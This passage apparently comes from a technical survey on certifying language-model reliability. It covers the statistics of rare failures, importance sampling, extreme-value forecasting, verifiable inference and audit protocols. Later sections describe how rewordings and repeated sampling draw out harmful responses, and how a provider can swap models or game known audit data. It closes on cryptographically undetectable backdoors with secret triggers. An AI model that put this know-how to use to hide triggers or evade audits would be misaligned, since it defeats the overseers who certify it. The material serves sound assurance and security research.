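*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA, also published in 1993, calculates how long it would take to test for a similar target. A system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing during a ten-hour mission runs for an average of 10¹⁰ hours before it fails. Waiting for one failure would take, on average, about 1.1 million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

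Programmers normally fix bugs as they find them, and a "reliability growth model" uses the record of past failures to predict how reliable the latest version is. Butler and Finelli fitted one to a program whose failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

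Progress in removing faults slows because testing tends to reveal the most frequent ones first. Littlewood and Strigini cite large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. They add that a fix can introduce a new fault worse than the old one, so clean tests of the earlier version are only partial evidence for the repaired one. The same applies to a language model that a developer retrains after a failure.

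Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but are quick to test. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time for the same target falls to 1.3 years. The exception doesn't cover a popular language model, which handles more inputs in use than an assessor could test.

Later work did not remove the limit. Strigini and Fenton (1996), in *Rigorously Assessing Software Reliability and Safety*, still considered it impossible to soundly demonstrate very high dependability before the software is in operation. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing of software but states that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

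### What prior evidence can add

An assessor usually knows something about a system before testing it, such as how it was designed or how similar systems have performed. Bayesian statistics combines this knowledge with the test results. If the assessor starts out treating every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then after n clean tests the probability that the next m will also be clean is:

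(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After a million tests without a failure, the chance of another million without one is about one half, and the chance of another billion without one is about 0.1%.

A more favourable starting belief leads to a more favourable conclusion, but the improvement comes from the belief and not from the tests. Suppose the assessor thinks it equally likely that a model never fails and that it fails once in 100 million responses. A million clean tests raise the probability that it never fails from 50% to 50.25%, because either model would almost certainly pass. Someone who claims 99% confidence that the model never fails must therefore base nearly all of that confidence on something other than the tests. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining several kinds of evidence lets an assessor establish higher reliability, but not ultra-high reliability.

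Prior evidence is more useful when a system's structure lets the assessor multiply two modest probabilities. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes a method of this kind, which could be used when an engineer pairs a complex component with a backup simple enough that it may contain no faults. If the complex component fails on at most 1 in 10,000 demands, and the assessor is 99.9% sure that the backup is faultless, the probability that both fail on a given demand is at most 1 in 10 million. The multiplication is valid because whether the backup contains a fault does not depend on which demand arrives. The method could work for a controller with a formally verified backup, but it is much harder to apply to harmful text, because nobody has a definition of harm that an assessor could use to judge a filter faultless.

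### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures more common and then corrects for the change. The assessor draws samples from a distribution q in which failures are frequent, instead of the normal distribution p. Each failure x then counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) × (sum of p(x)/q(x) over all failures seen)

Suppose one type of failure normally has a probability of 1 in a million, and q raises it to 1 in 100. Each sampled failure then counts as 1/10,000 of a failure. About 100 failures appear in 10,000 samples, which gives the correct estimate of 1 in a million.

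Now suppose a second type of failure has a normal probability of 1 in 100,000, but whoever designed q did not know about it, and q produces it only once in a billion samples. The assessor will almost certainly never see it. The estimate will still be 1 in a million when the true rate is 11 in a million, and nothing in the samples will reveal the error. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this problem under-coverage. In effect, the method replaces the missing data with an assumption that q covers every important type of failure.

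In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested the method on small transformers with one, two or four layers. They estimated how often a random input would make a chosen token the model's top prediction. For reference values, they ran the models on about 4.3 billion inputs from each of eight distributions, then selected tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 model runs, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these tokens even once. Importance sampling was the most accurate.

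However, Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates with a curve fitted to the reference values before scoring the methods. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) object that an assessor would not have those values. They repeated the comparison without the adjustment and found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens.

Later studies applied importance sampling to a model's random responses to a fixed prompt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, drew responses from a less safe version of each model they tested. With 10 to 20 times fewer samples, their estimates of harmful-response rates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples. Yang and colleagues estimated probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹ in models of up to about 2.6 billion weights. They chose events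 whose true probability they could establish independently, such as the appearance of particular tokens. For token events rarer than 1 in 10 million, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the computation used to train the altered model. With 128 samples per estimate on the older model GPT-2, the typical error in 95% of repeated runs was within a factor of about 16.

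*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used black-box access to study failures on school mathematics problems whose names and numbers can be changed. The failures were highly concentrated: in one problem about juggling, 82% of the errors made by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. By learning to sample such cases more often, the method needed up to 156 times fewer model runs. But it learns only from failures it has already found, and the study excluded combinations of model and problem with too few failures. "Five nines" means 99.999% accuracy, but the estimated failure rates were mostly between 0.01% and 0.1%, 10 to 100 times higher than that standard allows.

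Importance sampling can still support a guaranteed lower limit on the failure rate. The estimate is never negative, and its average over repeated runs cannot exceed the true rate. By Markov's inequality, the chance that it is more than 20 times the true rate is at most 5%. An assessor who fixes the sampling distribution q in advance can divide the estimate by 20 and report the result as a lower limit with 95% confidence. No similar rule gives an upper limit, because a type of failure that q misses could have any probability.

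### Estimating without finding a failure

Finding even one failure is sometimes impractical. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles its input. Nobody knows a feasible way to find an input that produces a chosen output, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the function as random.

Activation extrapolation applies this idea to a network's internal values, called activations. Wu and Hilton's main version records the activations just before the final prediction for a sample of ordinary inputs. It splits each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 real sets yield about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token.

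The method assumes that the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. If x is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then x and x² are uncorrelated even though x determines x². Parulekar and Liu found that the method systematically overestimated probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens. An overestimate is the safer error in a certificate, but the method is not guaranteed to always err in that direction.

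Parulekar and Liu's own method uses multilevel splitting, which divides a rare event into more common stages. If a tenth of the samples pass each of nine successive thresholds, the overall probability is 10⁻⁹. After each stage, the program discards the samples below the threshold, copies the rest and randomly alters the copies while keeping them above it. In this version, the samples are artificial activations drawn from a distribution fitted to real ones. The estimates were less biased than those from activation extrapolation but more scattered, and some were far too low because the fitted distribution did not match the real one in its tails.

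*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applied splitting with black-box access to twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. For these two frontier models, it estimated how often they produced extremely long responses. The method needed as few as 200 queries, partly because length provides natural intermediate stages. A behavior that is either present or absent would need some other measure of how close a response came to it. The prompts came from a mathematical formula, not from users, so the paper presents its results as a way to compare models, not as estimates of failure rates in deployment.

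### Forecasting the worst prompt

Extreme-value theory describes how the largest values in a sample tend to grow as the sample gets bigger. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used it to predict the behavior of a model on many more prompts than they had tested. For each test prompt, they measured the probability p that the model's response would show the unwanted behavior, and converted it to a score:

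ψ = −ln(−ln p)

They assumed that, among the highest-scoring prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls linearly with that score. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it.

This means the exponent of the worst prompt's probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a probability of about 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has one of about 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast is about 10^(−2.67), or 1 in 460, for 10,000 prompts and about 10^(−1.78), or 1 in 60, for 100,000.

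When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out other wordings. Across a wider range of sample sizes, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, so they are estimates and not upper bounds.

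The largest deployments they simulated were about a thousand times the size of the test sets. Forecasting from a thousand prompts to a billion would extend the line by a factor of a million, without any check that it stays straight. They also drew the test and deployment prompts from the same distribution and did not study attackers who adapt to the model.

Angell and colleagues combined this kind of forecasting with importance sampling to estimate the probability of any harmful response. They used 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded prompts to predict the worst cases among the other 70%. The predictions were accurate, but they covered a set only a little over twice the size of the one used to make them.

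### Proving that a model fails at least this often

Nazeri and colleagues calculate their lower limit by treating the possible responses to a prompt as a tree in which each branch adds a token. The probability of reaching a point in the tree is the product of the token probabilities along the way. Once a response becomes harmful, the program adds the branch's entire probability to a running total and stops exploring that branch, as Beaver does with leaks. The running total cannot exceed the true probability of a harmful response.

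A heuristic chooses which branches to explore first. If it chooses badly, the bound will be low, but it will still be valid.

In the experiments, the program generated about 1,000 tokens per run. Nazeri and colleagues compared each result with ordinary sampling using the same number of tokens, which found no harmful responses. The table gives some results for runs in which the model could choose only among its ten most likely tokens at each step.

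| Model and prompt | Temperature | Proved lower bound | Upper limit from sampling, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, first prompt | 0.6 | 8.4 × 10⁻²³ | 26.4% |
| Phi-4, first prompt | 1.0 | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 26.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, second prompt | 0.2 | 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, second prompt | 1.0 | 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, third prompt | 0.4 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 10.0% |

The two limits are very far apart. For Llama on the second prompt at temperature 1.0, the upper limit is about 120,000 times the lower one. The lower limit for Phi-4 at temperature 1.0 would amount to one harmful response in about 120 years if users sent that prompt a billion times a day. It proves that the probability is not zero, but a developer could reasonably ignore a rate that low if it were the true one. For the first two prompts, the judge was a short list of words, so the proof covers responses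 containing those words, and those responses may not be harmful.

The same calculation could in principle give an upper bound, by adding up the probabilities of harmless responses and subtracting the total from 1. But a response that begins harmlessly can still turn harmful, so the program has to follow each one to its end before counting it. If each of a response's 128 tokens had a probability of 90%, the whole response would have a probability of only about 1 in 700,000, and counting it would barely lower the upper bound from 100%. To prove a failure rate below 1 in a million, the program would have to find harmless responses that together make up more than 99.9999% of the total probability. This is easier when responses are short, because a few of them can account for most of the probability.

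An assessor who finds some of a model's failures can therefore prove that it fails at least a certain fraction of the time, but to prove that it fails at most that often, the assessor has to account for almost everything the model might do.

### Deliberate attackers

A bound on the average failure rate gives each prompt a weight equal to its share of normal use. Let D(x) be that share for prompt x, and let b be the bound on the average. The prompt's own failure probability p(x) can then be as high as:

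p(x) ≤ b / D(x)

If D(x) is smaller than b, the formula allows a failure probability of 100% on x. A bound of 1 in a billion therefore does not limit the failure probability on a prompt that makes up less than a billionth of normal use, and an attacker can easily write a prompt that nobody has sent before.

Small changes in wording can greatly change the probability that a model responds harmfully. Angell and colleagues had a separate model write 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, without trying to make them more effective as attacks. For one request, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful response was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording.

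Attackers can also repeat a request. Angell and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful requests. When the model answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When they randomly sampled 10,000 responses to each request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

Wu and Hilton suggest using a distribution broad enough to give every possible input some probability. To rule out even one prompt that always fails, the bound on the average would have to be smaller than that prompt's probability. If all 10⁹⁴ prompts of twenty tokens were equally likely, the bound would have to be below 10⁻⁹⁴. Yang and colleagues could check their estimates only for events with probabilities of about 10⁻⁹ or higher.

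### When a red team finds nothing

A red team is a group of people or programs that search for inputs that make a model fail. Finding such an input proves the model can fail, but does not show how often it fails in normal use.

A red team that finds nothing gives the assessor evidence against failures that are easy to find with the methods, access and time the team had. It does not give a failure rate, because the team did not draw its inputs from a known distribution. Jones and colleagues note that an automated search can miss a behavior by looking at the wrong kind of input or by stopping at a result that only looks like the best one. Wu and Hilton add that training a model against failures found by one search method generally gives weak protection against failures found by other methods. A developer who fixes everything a red team found may therefore pass that team's next search but fail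 a different team's. A planted trigger is even harder to find, because someone has designed it to stay hidden.

An assessor can get a statistical result from an unsuccessful search by treating each attacker, rather than each prompt, as one test. Suppose the assessor recruits 20 people at random from a defined group, such as professional security testers, and gives each 40 hours to work alone. If none succeeds, the assessor can state with 95% confidence that at most 14% of that group would succeed under the same conditions. Lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300 people. The result would not cover attackers with more time or better tools, and it would lose much of its value if one successful attacker published a method others could copy.

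## Tying the certificate to the model in use

A certificate describes the network that the assessor examined, but customers use a service that runs on someone else's computers. A developer could pass the examination with one model and serve another, to save money or to hide something. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) adds that even if the developer is honest, a routing service could substitute a cheaper model, or an attacker could tamper with the text on its way to the customer. The text of an answer does not reliably show which model wrote it. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a research meeting, reports that proving which version is running seems feasible with current methods and would help auditors whose results cover only one version.

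### What can change after the assessment

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider can cut its costs unnoticed. It can serve a smaller or older model, skip layers, drop earlier parts of a conversation, shorten the model's reasoning or return a stored answer to a similar question. It can also quantise more heavily, storing numbers with fewer bits. Other changes, such as adding a tool or relaxing a filter, have nothing to do with cost.

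| Part that changes | Example | What it takes to detect the change |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A smaller or retrained model | A commitment to the weights |
| Quantisation | 4 bits per weight instead of 16 | A commitment to the numbers as stored in use |
| System prompt and settings | Less reasoning per answer | A commitment that includes them |
| Safety filters | A more permissive filter | A separate commitment, if the filter is another model |
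| Tools | A different search engine | A commitment to the tool settings, which cannot show that a tool's output is true |
| Hardware and software | A different order of addition | Exact integer arithmetic, or checks with a stated tolerance |

### Commitment, audit proof and answer proof

Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, describe the usual cryptographic route, which has three steps:

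1. The developer publishes a commitment, com = Commit(h; ρ), where h is the model and ρ is a random number. The commitment reveals nothing about h, and the developer cannot feasibly find a different model that fits it.
2. The developer gives the assessor a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model reaches the required score on the audit data. The commitment, the data and the score are public, while h and ρ stay secret.
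3. For each customer's prompt x, the developer proves that the answer y came from the committed model.

A commitment often uses a Merkle tree. A program splits the weights into blocks and computes a hash of each, a short value that changes if the block changes. It then hashes the hashes in groups until one value remains. The developer can later prove that a block belongs to the tree by revealing only that block and the other hashes needed to recompute the final value.

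*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) writes the statement in the third step as y = F(W, x, r), where W is the committed weights and r is the seed that determines the random choice of tokens. Whoever runs the server must not choose r, since they could try many seeds and keep the answer they liked best.

### Checking a computation without repeating it

Most of a network's work consists of adding up products, and a method called sumcheck lets an assessor check a very long sum quickly. Suppose the developer claims that a polynomial g, added up over every combination of zeros and ones, gives the total H:

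Σ g(b₁, …, bₙ) = H

The developer sends g₁(X), the same sum with the first variable left open. The assessor checks that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = H and picks a random number r₁. The developer must then show that the remaining sum, with r₁ in place of the first variable, equals g₁(r₁). Each round removes one variable, so after n rounds only the value g(r₁, …, rₙ) is left to check, and the developer proves it from the commitments. A sum of about a billion terms takes thirty rounds.

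A developer who claims a false total has to send a wrong polynomial at some point. Two different polynomials of degree d agree on at most d points, so if the assessor picks from q numbers, the false claim survives with probability at most nd/q. In practice, a hash of the earlier messages replaces the assessor's random choices, so anyone can check the finished proof later. In Sable, q is about 2¹²⁴, and Solberg puts the error of the whole protocol at 2⁻¹⁰³ in an idealised model of the hash function.

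Softmax and other nonlinear functions don't reduce to sums of products, so the developer proves that each of their input-output pairs appears in a public table of correct values.

These methods calculate with whole numbers modulo a prime, so the developer has to replace the network's floating-point arithmetic. Intermediate totals must also stay below the prime, because a relation can hold modulo a prime but be false in ordinary arithmetic, as 5 + 4 = 2 does modulo 7. Sable's constraints include limits that keep both sides of every relation below its prime, which is about 2.1 billion.

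Integer arithmetic avoids the rounding problems described earlier, but the integer version is a slightly different model. The integer version of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with about 32 billion weights, had the same top choice of next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a test text. The assessor therefore has to examine the integer version, and the developer has to serve it.

### What proofs of inference cost in 2026

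In 2024, a system called zkLLM took up to 15 minutes to prove one inference by a model with 13 billion weights. Newer systems are faster and handle larger models.

| System | Largest model | Proving speed | Proof size | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve (Anthropic) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion weights, of which each token uses 16.15 billion | About 111 tokens per second on one H100 | About 18.8 MB | Yes |
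| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor | 134.8 MiB | No |

By default, a FlashProve proof covers a single token, the model's top choice after a given text. An optional policy covers every token of a reply, but against a looser standard. Solberg points out that FlashProve does not check random sampling or detect when someone has cut a reply short. A Sable proof covers every token, the sampling and the decision to stop, but it leaks some information about the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would expose a closed model. Sable therefore suits open models and auditors who are allowed to see the weights.

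Generating a proof still takes far longer than running the model. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. Song gives FlashProve's overhead as 71 to 93 times the time a standard server needs to process the text. A popular service could not do this for every answer, but an audit needs proofs for only a sample. At Sable's price of 6.4 cents per 4,096-token request, proving the 2,995 answers needed to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would cost about $190 and take one processor a little over three days.

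After the audit, customers could demand proofs for a few randomly chosen answers they have already received. If the provider had used another model for 1% of its answers, 299 such demands would have a 95% chance of exposing the substitution.

In Song's own system, FlashProve-Next, the provider runs its ordinary floating-point model, commits to the intermediate results and proves only a random selection of the steps in each answer's computation, within a rounding tolerance. If a share σ of the computation is wrong, k random checks all miss it with probability (1 − σ)^k. With σ = 0.5 and 105 checks, that probability is 2⁻¹⁰⁵, so the provider's chance of ever passing with a wrong computation is negligible even over 2⁶⁴ attempts.

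The default settings use σ = 0.5, so a provider could skip almost half of the computation in every answer and still pass. Song chose this threshold to catch wholesale substitution, in which nearly every step is wrong. Lowering σ to 0.1 raises the number of checks from 315 to 2,073 and multiplies the work of proving by about 6.6. The largest model with a full timing has only 0.6 billion weights, and each proof takes 450 seconds.

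### PANDA: robustness proofs with secret weights

PANDA, a system from *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026), also lets a developer prove a property for every input in a region without showing anyone the weights. The developer first runs CROWN as usual, enclosing each unit between two straight lines. They then commit to the weights and to every line and limit that CROWN used, and prove only that these numbers pass the necessary checks.

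For a ReLU unit, the proof shows that the two lines have the form described earlier. For a smooth S-shaped unit, such as a sigmoid, the gap between the line and the curve must also be checked. The gap is smallest either at an end of the range or where the line and the curve have the same slope. They have the same slope at two points at most, so checking those points and the two ends covers the whole range.

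The largest network had 2.9 million weights and classified handwritten digits. With ReLU units, proving its robustness around one image took 226 seconds on one processor core, and checking the proof took under 10 seconds. CROWN alone needed 0.44 seconds. For the medical classifier from the safeNLP benchmark, PANDA took 23 seconds to prove a claim and less than a second to check it. In the tests, PANDA proved every claim that CROWN had proved.

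However, Zhong and colleagues acknowledge a soundness gap in PANDA. The proof covers a version of the calculation that uses rounded integers and does not establish that the floating-point network is robust. One reason is that rescaling rounds numbers down. An upper limit of 0.6004 stored to two decimal places becomes 0.60, which would wrongly pass a test for "at most 0.6".

In the main results, PANDA's bounds differed from CROWN's by less than 0.3% for ReLU networks at 14-bit precision and by up to 6.3% for networks with other units. These measurements are reassuring for ordinary networks, but not for one that a dishonest developer designed to exploit the rounding. Zhong and colleagues leave proving a limit on the rounding error to future work and mention a slower system, Azkaban, that has a proved limit. They timed a version without zero knowledge and expect the zero-knowledge version to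 take longer by a small constant factor.

### When the developer knows the audit data

A zero-knowledge proof of an audit result covers one set of test cases. Luck and colleagues show that the result can be almost worthless if the developer knew those cases before committing to the model. In their experiments, a model could score over 99% on the audit data and under 30% on fresh data from the same distribution. Fairness audits failed in the same way. Some models made favorable decisions about men and women at nearly equal rates on the audit data, but the gap between those rates was close to the maximum on fresh data.

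The cryptography worked as designed. The developer trained the model correctly on data it chose, committed to the model, and proved a true statement about the audit set. A proof of correct training would not have helped, and standard statistical comparisons between the training and audit data did not help either.

The experiments used six public datasets, including records about income, credit and criminal reoffending. Audit sets had 1,000 cases, or 500 for the smallest dataset. Accuracy and fairness audits could fail even if the developer knew only a small part of the audit set. The main experiments used decision trees, which are much simpler than neural networks and can easily memorise individual cases. Results for neural networks are preliminary, so the exact figures may not apply to them.

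Luck and colleagues also examined nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. Three of the six offered no protection. The other three didn't specify the procedure in enough detail to be sure, but suggested using public datasets, which would make them vulnerable. The three schemes not among those six resist the attack, but they too guarantee results only for the data they check.

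### Fresh test data as a protocol

The remedy is to choose the test data independently of both the model and its training data. Luck and colleagues turn this into a protocol:

1. The developer commits to the model.
2. The assessor draws n new cases at random from the agreed distribution and sends them to the developer.
3. The developer proves in zero knowledge that the committed model meets the test on those cases.
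4. The assessor accepts or rejects, and any certificate names the commitment.

For an accuracy claim, let t be the permitted error rate and δ a margin. The assessor accepts if the error rate on the sample is at most t + δ. A model whose true error rate is at most t then passes, and one whose true rate exceeds t + 2δ fails, except with a probability of at most:

2 × exp(−2nδ²)

With 10,000 cases and a margin of 2 percentage points, this probability is below 1 in 1,000. If the permitted error rate is 5%, the assessor accepts an observed rate of up to 7% and can certify a true rate of at most 9%. The exact binomial limits described earlier give tighter results when failures are rare.

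Existing proof systems can serve as the third step, so the protocol requires little new cryptography. It requires a steady supply of new test cases, because the developer sees them in the second step and the assessor cannot safely reuse them. As with any sampling test, the assessor also has to count repeated attempts. Public benchmarks do not meet the independence condition.

### Hardware attestation

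Some processors contain a trusted execution environment, an isolated area that protects code and data even from the machine's operator. The processor computes a hash of the software loaded there and signs it with a protected key. If the hash also covers the weights, an assessor can compare it with the hash of the examined model. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes a related use, in which only servers proven trustworthy can decrypt customers' data.

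Attestation avoids the heavy computation of a cryptographic proof, but the assessor has to trust the hardware. According to Song, this includes trusting the chip maker's master keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to side channels, which leak secrets through signs such as timing. Song adds that the method works only on particular confidential-computing processors, not on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

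Large models may also exceed the protected memory. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, avoid this limit with AFTUNE, a system that covers both fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and inference. The provider works at normal speed on ordinary hardware and records hashes of the intermediate values at the edges of small blocks, each covering a few layers and a few training steps. The customer later picks random blocks, and a trusted environment recomputes them and compares the results, allowing for small rounding differences.

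Random checks work well against widespread cheating. Suppose a training run has 8,000 blocks and the customer checks 80. The customer has a 98% chance of finding at least one falsified block if the provider falsified 5% of them, but only a 1% chance if the provider falsified just one. Jin and colleagues also don't analyze attacks on the trusted hardware itself.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes stronger hardware for use between rival states. A tamper-proof enclosure would hold the AI chip and a second processor, which would monitor the chip's inputs and outputs and sign claims about them, such as how much computation a training run used or how a model scored on a test. Opening the enclosure would erase the signing keys. The design would be open source so that every side could inspect it. Petrie and colleagues consider some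 version feasible but list several unsolved technical problems. All parties would also need to trust the supply chain.

### Statistical tests for a substituted model

An assessor can look for substitution by comparing the deployed model's behavior with that of the examined model. With black-box access, this means sending the same prompts to both and testing whether the answers follow the same distribution. If the provider uses another model for only a tenth of its answers, the difference between the distributions shrinks tenfold, and the assessor may need up to about 100 times as many queries to detect it. The provider may also recognize the test prompts and send them to the examined model.

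Internal values offer much more information. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider returns a compact fingerprint of the network's activations, which can reveal changes to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision. To check a fingerprint, the assessor needs the weights to recompute the activations. An assessor with white-box access can do this, but an ordinary customer of a closed model cannot.

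*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reduces the work by checking one random path through the network. The provider commits to all the activations. The assessor picks an output unit, recalculates its value from the units that feed into it, picks one of those units at random and repeats the check until the path reaches the input. Proving takes milliseconds instead of minutes.

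In experiments on an image classifier and Llama-2-7B, the test always detected a model with very different behavior, and the researchers' attempted forgeries failed. The security argument assumes that the substitute behaves very differently, so it does not cover a slightly changed copy. The method also reveals some weights and activations.

Another option is to have two servers compute the same answer. If they disagree, a referee can narrow the dispute to a single step of the computation. The number of rounds this takes grows only with the logarithm of the model's size. The method works if at least one server is honest.

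| Method | What the assessor has to trust |
|---|---|
| Cryptographic proof | The cryptographic assumptions and the software that checks the proof |
| Hardware attestation | The chip maker, its firmware and the physical security of the chip |
| Activation fingerprint | That no other computation produces a close enough fingerprint |
| Comparison of outputs | That the provider treats test prompts like any others |
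| Two servers and a referee | That at least one server is honest |

### Proofs about how a model was made

A developer can use the same tools to prove that h = Train(S), where S includes the training data and the random numbers used in training. A valid proof shows that the stated procedure produced the committed model from the committed data, and therefore that the run used no other data.

Tan and colleagues estimate that proving a whole training run step by step would take 118,671 hours, or more than 13 years, for VGG-11, an image classifier far smaller than a modern language model. Proving their substitute, the measure of how stable the model's training error is, takes about 89 minutes.

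*zkLLMPoT* (2026) applies proofs of training to language models with 125 million to 13 billion weights. Committing to the weights takes 124 to 142 seconds per billion. Proving the covered operations for a single 512-token challenge, not an entire training run, takes 15.7 seconds for the smallest model and 130.6 seconds for the largest.

Some properties can hardly be certified in any other way. Differential privacy, for example, limits how much any one person's data can affect the result of training. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set A of possible models:

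P(Train(D) is in A) ≤ e^ε × P(Train(D′) is in A) + δ

Small values of ε and δ mean strong privacy. The guarantee is a property of the training procedure, which deliberately adds random noise, and not of any one set of weights. An assessor who examines the weights can find evidence of a privacy failure but cannot establish the guarantee.

Confidential-DPproof lets a developer prove in zero knowledge that it followed the standard private training procedure. Luck and colleagues found that a dishonest developer could still obtain a certificate for a model with much weaker privacy than stated, because the guarantee also depends on assumptions about the training data. Fresh test data does not solve this, since the developer must supply the training data. They suggest having each person sign their own record so that the proof could cover the data's origin, but they leave an efficient version to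 future work.

A proof about training supports claims about data use, privacy and compliance with a procedure. Claims about behavior still need tests or proofs on the finished model, because no one can reliably predict from the data and the training program what a large network will do on new inputs. In the study by Luck and colleagues, the models that failed on fresh data had all been trained by a correct procedure. Even authentic training data can contain errors or teach unwanted behavior. A developer could also repeat training with different random numbers and commit only to the run it preferred.

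### Proofs in which the developer helps

In an interactive proof such as sumcheck, the developer does the heavy computation and answers the assessor's random questions. This can help even where no short written proof exists, as is probably the case for some properties of ReLU networks. For a finite set of inputs, the developer could use sumcheck to show that the number of counterexamples is zero, with little work for the assessor. The method makes the result easier to check but not easier to find, since the developer's work could still grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

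Interaction can also reduce the amount of data the assessor needs. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2021), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, study the claim that a model h is nearly the best in some class of models C:

error(h) ≤ (lowest error of any model in C) + ε

An assessor can estimate the error of the model h from a modest sample without help. Showing that no other model in the class is much better is harder. In probably approximately correct (PAC) verification, an untrusted developer helps the assessor check this, and the assessor wrongly accepts only with small probability, whatever the developer does.

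For one class with complexity d, learning a good model takes a number of examples proportional to d, but verifying one takes only about √d. If d is a million, that is roughly a thousand examples instead of a million, ignoring constant factors. For another class, the developer needs labels for inputs it chooses, while the assessor needs only random examples. The paper also describes a class for which verification needs almost as many examples as learning. All of these are simple mathematical classes, and the results do not carry over directly to large neural networks.

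*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to prove to a verifier that each of its answers is correct. Its example is the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 84 and 60, the model answers 12 and also outputs the numbers −2 and 3. The verifier checks that 12 divides both 84 and 60, and that −2 × 84 + 3 × 60 = 12. The equation shows that every common divisor of 84 and 60 also divides 12, so no common divisor is larger than 12.

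A self-proving model may fail to give a valid proof, but the verifier will not accept a wrong answer from any model. The customer therefore does not need to know which model is running, what data it learned from or whether the provider has changed it. This works only for questions with a precise test of correctness, so a self-proving model could certify a calculation in a medical answer but not the safety of the advice as a whole.

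## Hidden behavior that testing cannot rule out

A commitment can show that customers are using the model the assessor examined, but not whether that model already contained a backdoor. A developer who plants a backdoor chooses which inputs set it off and can make them extremely rare. Assessors can often learn about accidental failures from common near misses, but a planted trigger need not have any.

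### Searching for a secret trigger

Suppose a model misbehaves on a fraction m of inputs. Each random query finds the behavior with probability m, so the probability that q queries find it at least once is:

1 − (1 − m)^q ≤ qm

Now suppose the trigger is a secret string of ten random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are about 10⁴⁷ such strings. In a prompt of 1,000 random tokens, the trigger could start at any of 991 positions, so m is about 10⁻⁴⁴. An assessor who had run a billion of these prompts every second since the beginning of the universe would have had about a 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ chance of finding the trigger.

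Choosing the prompts more cleverly doesn't help if the model behaves normally whenever the trigger is absent. The assessor learns from each normal answer only that the prompt did not contain the trigger. A prompt of 1,000 tokens contains at most 991 of the possible ten-token triggers, so q prompts rule out at most 991q of them. The developer can easily add one token to the trigger, which multiplies the number of prompts needed by about 50,000.

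As with other very rare failures, clean tests therefore barely change the probability that a backdoor exists.

### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some networks can contain a backdoor that no feasible test can detect, even by inspecting the weights. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company could secretly charge applicants to learn which digits of the requested amount to change to get the loan approved.

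In their definition, a backdoor consists of two programs. The program Backdoor trains a model h and also produces a secret key. The program Activate uses the key to turn an input x into a nearby input x′ for which h gives a different label. The backdoor is undetectable relative to an honest training program, Train, if every efficient test A satisfies:

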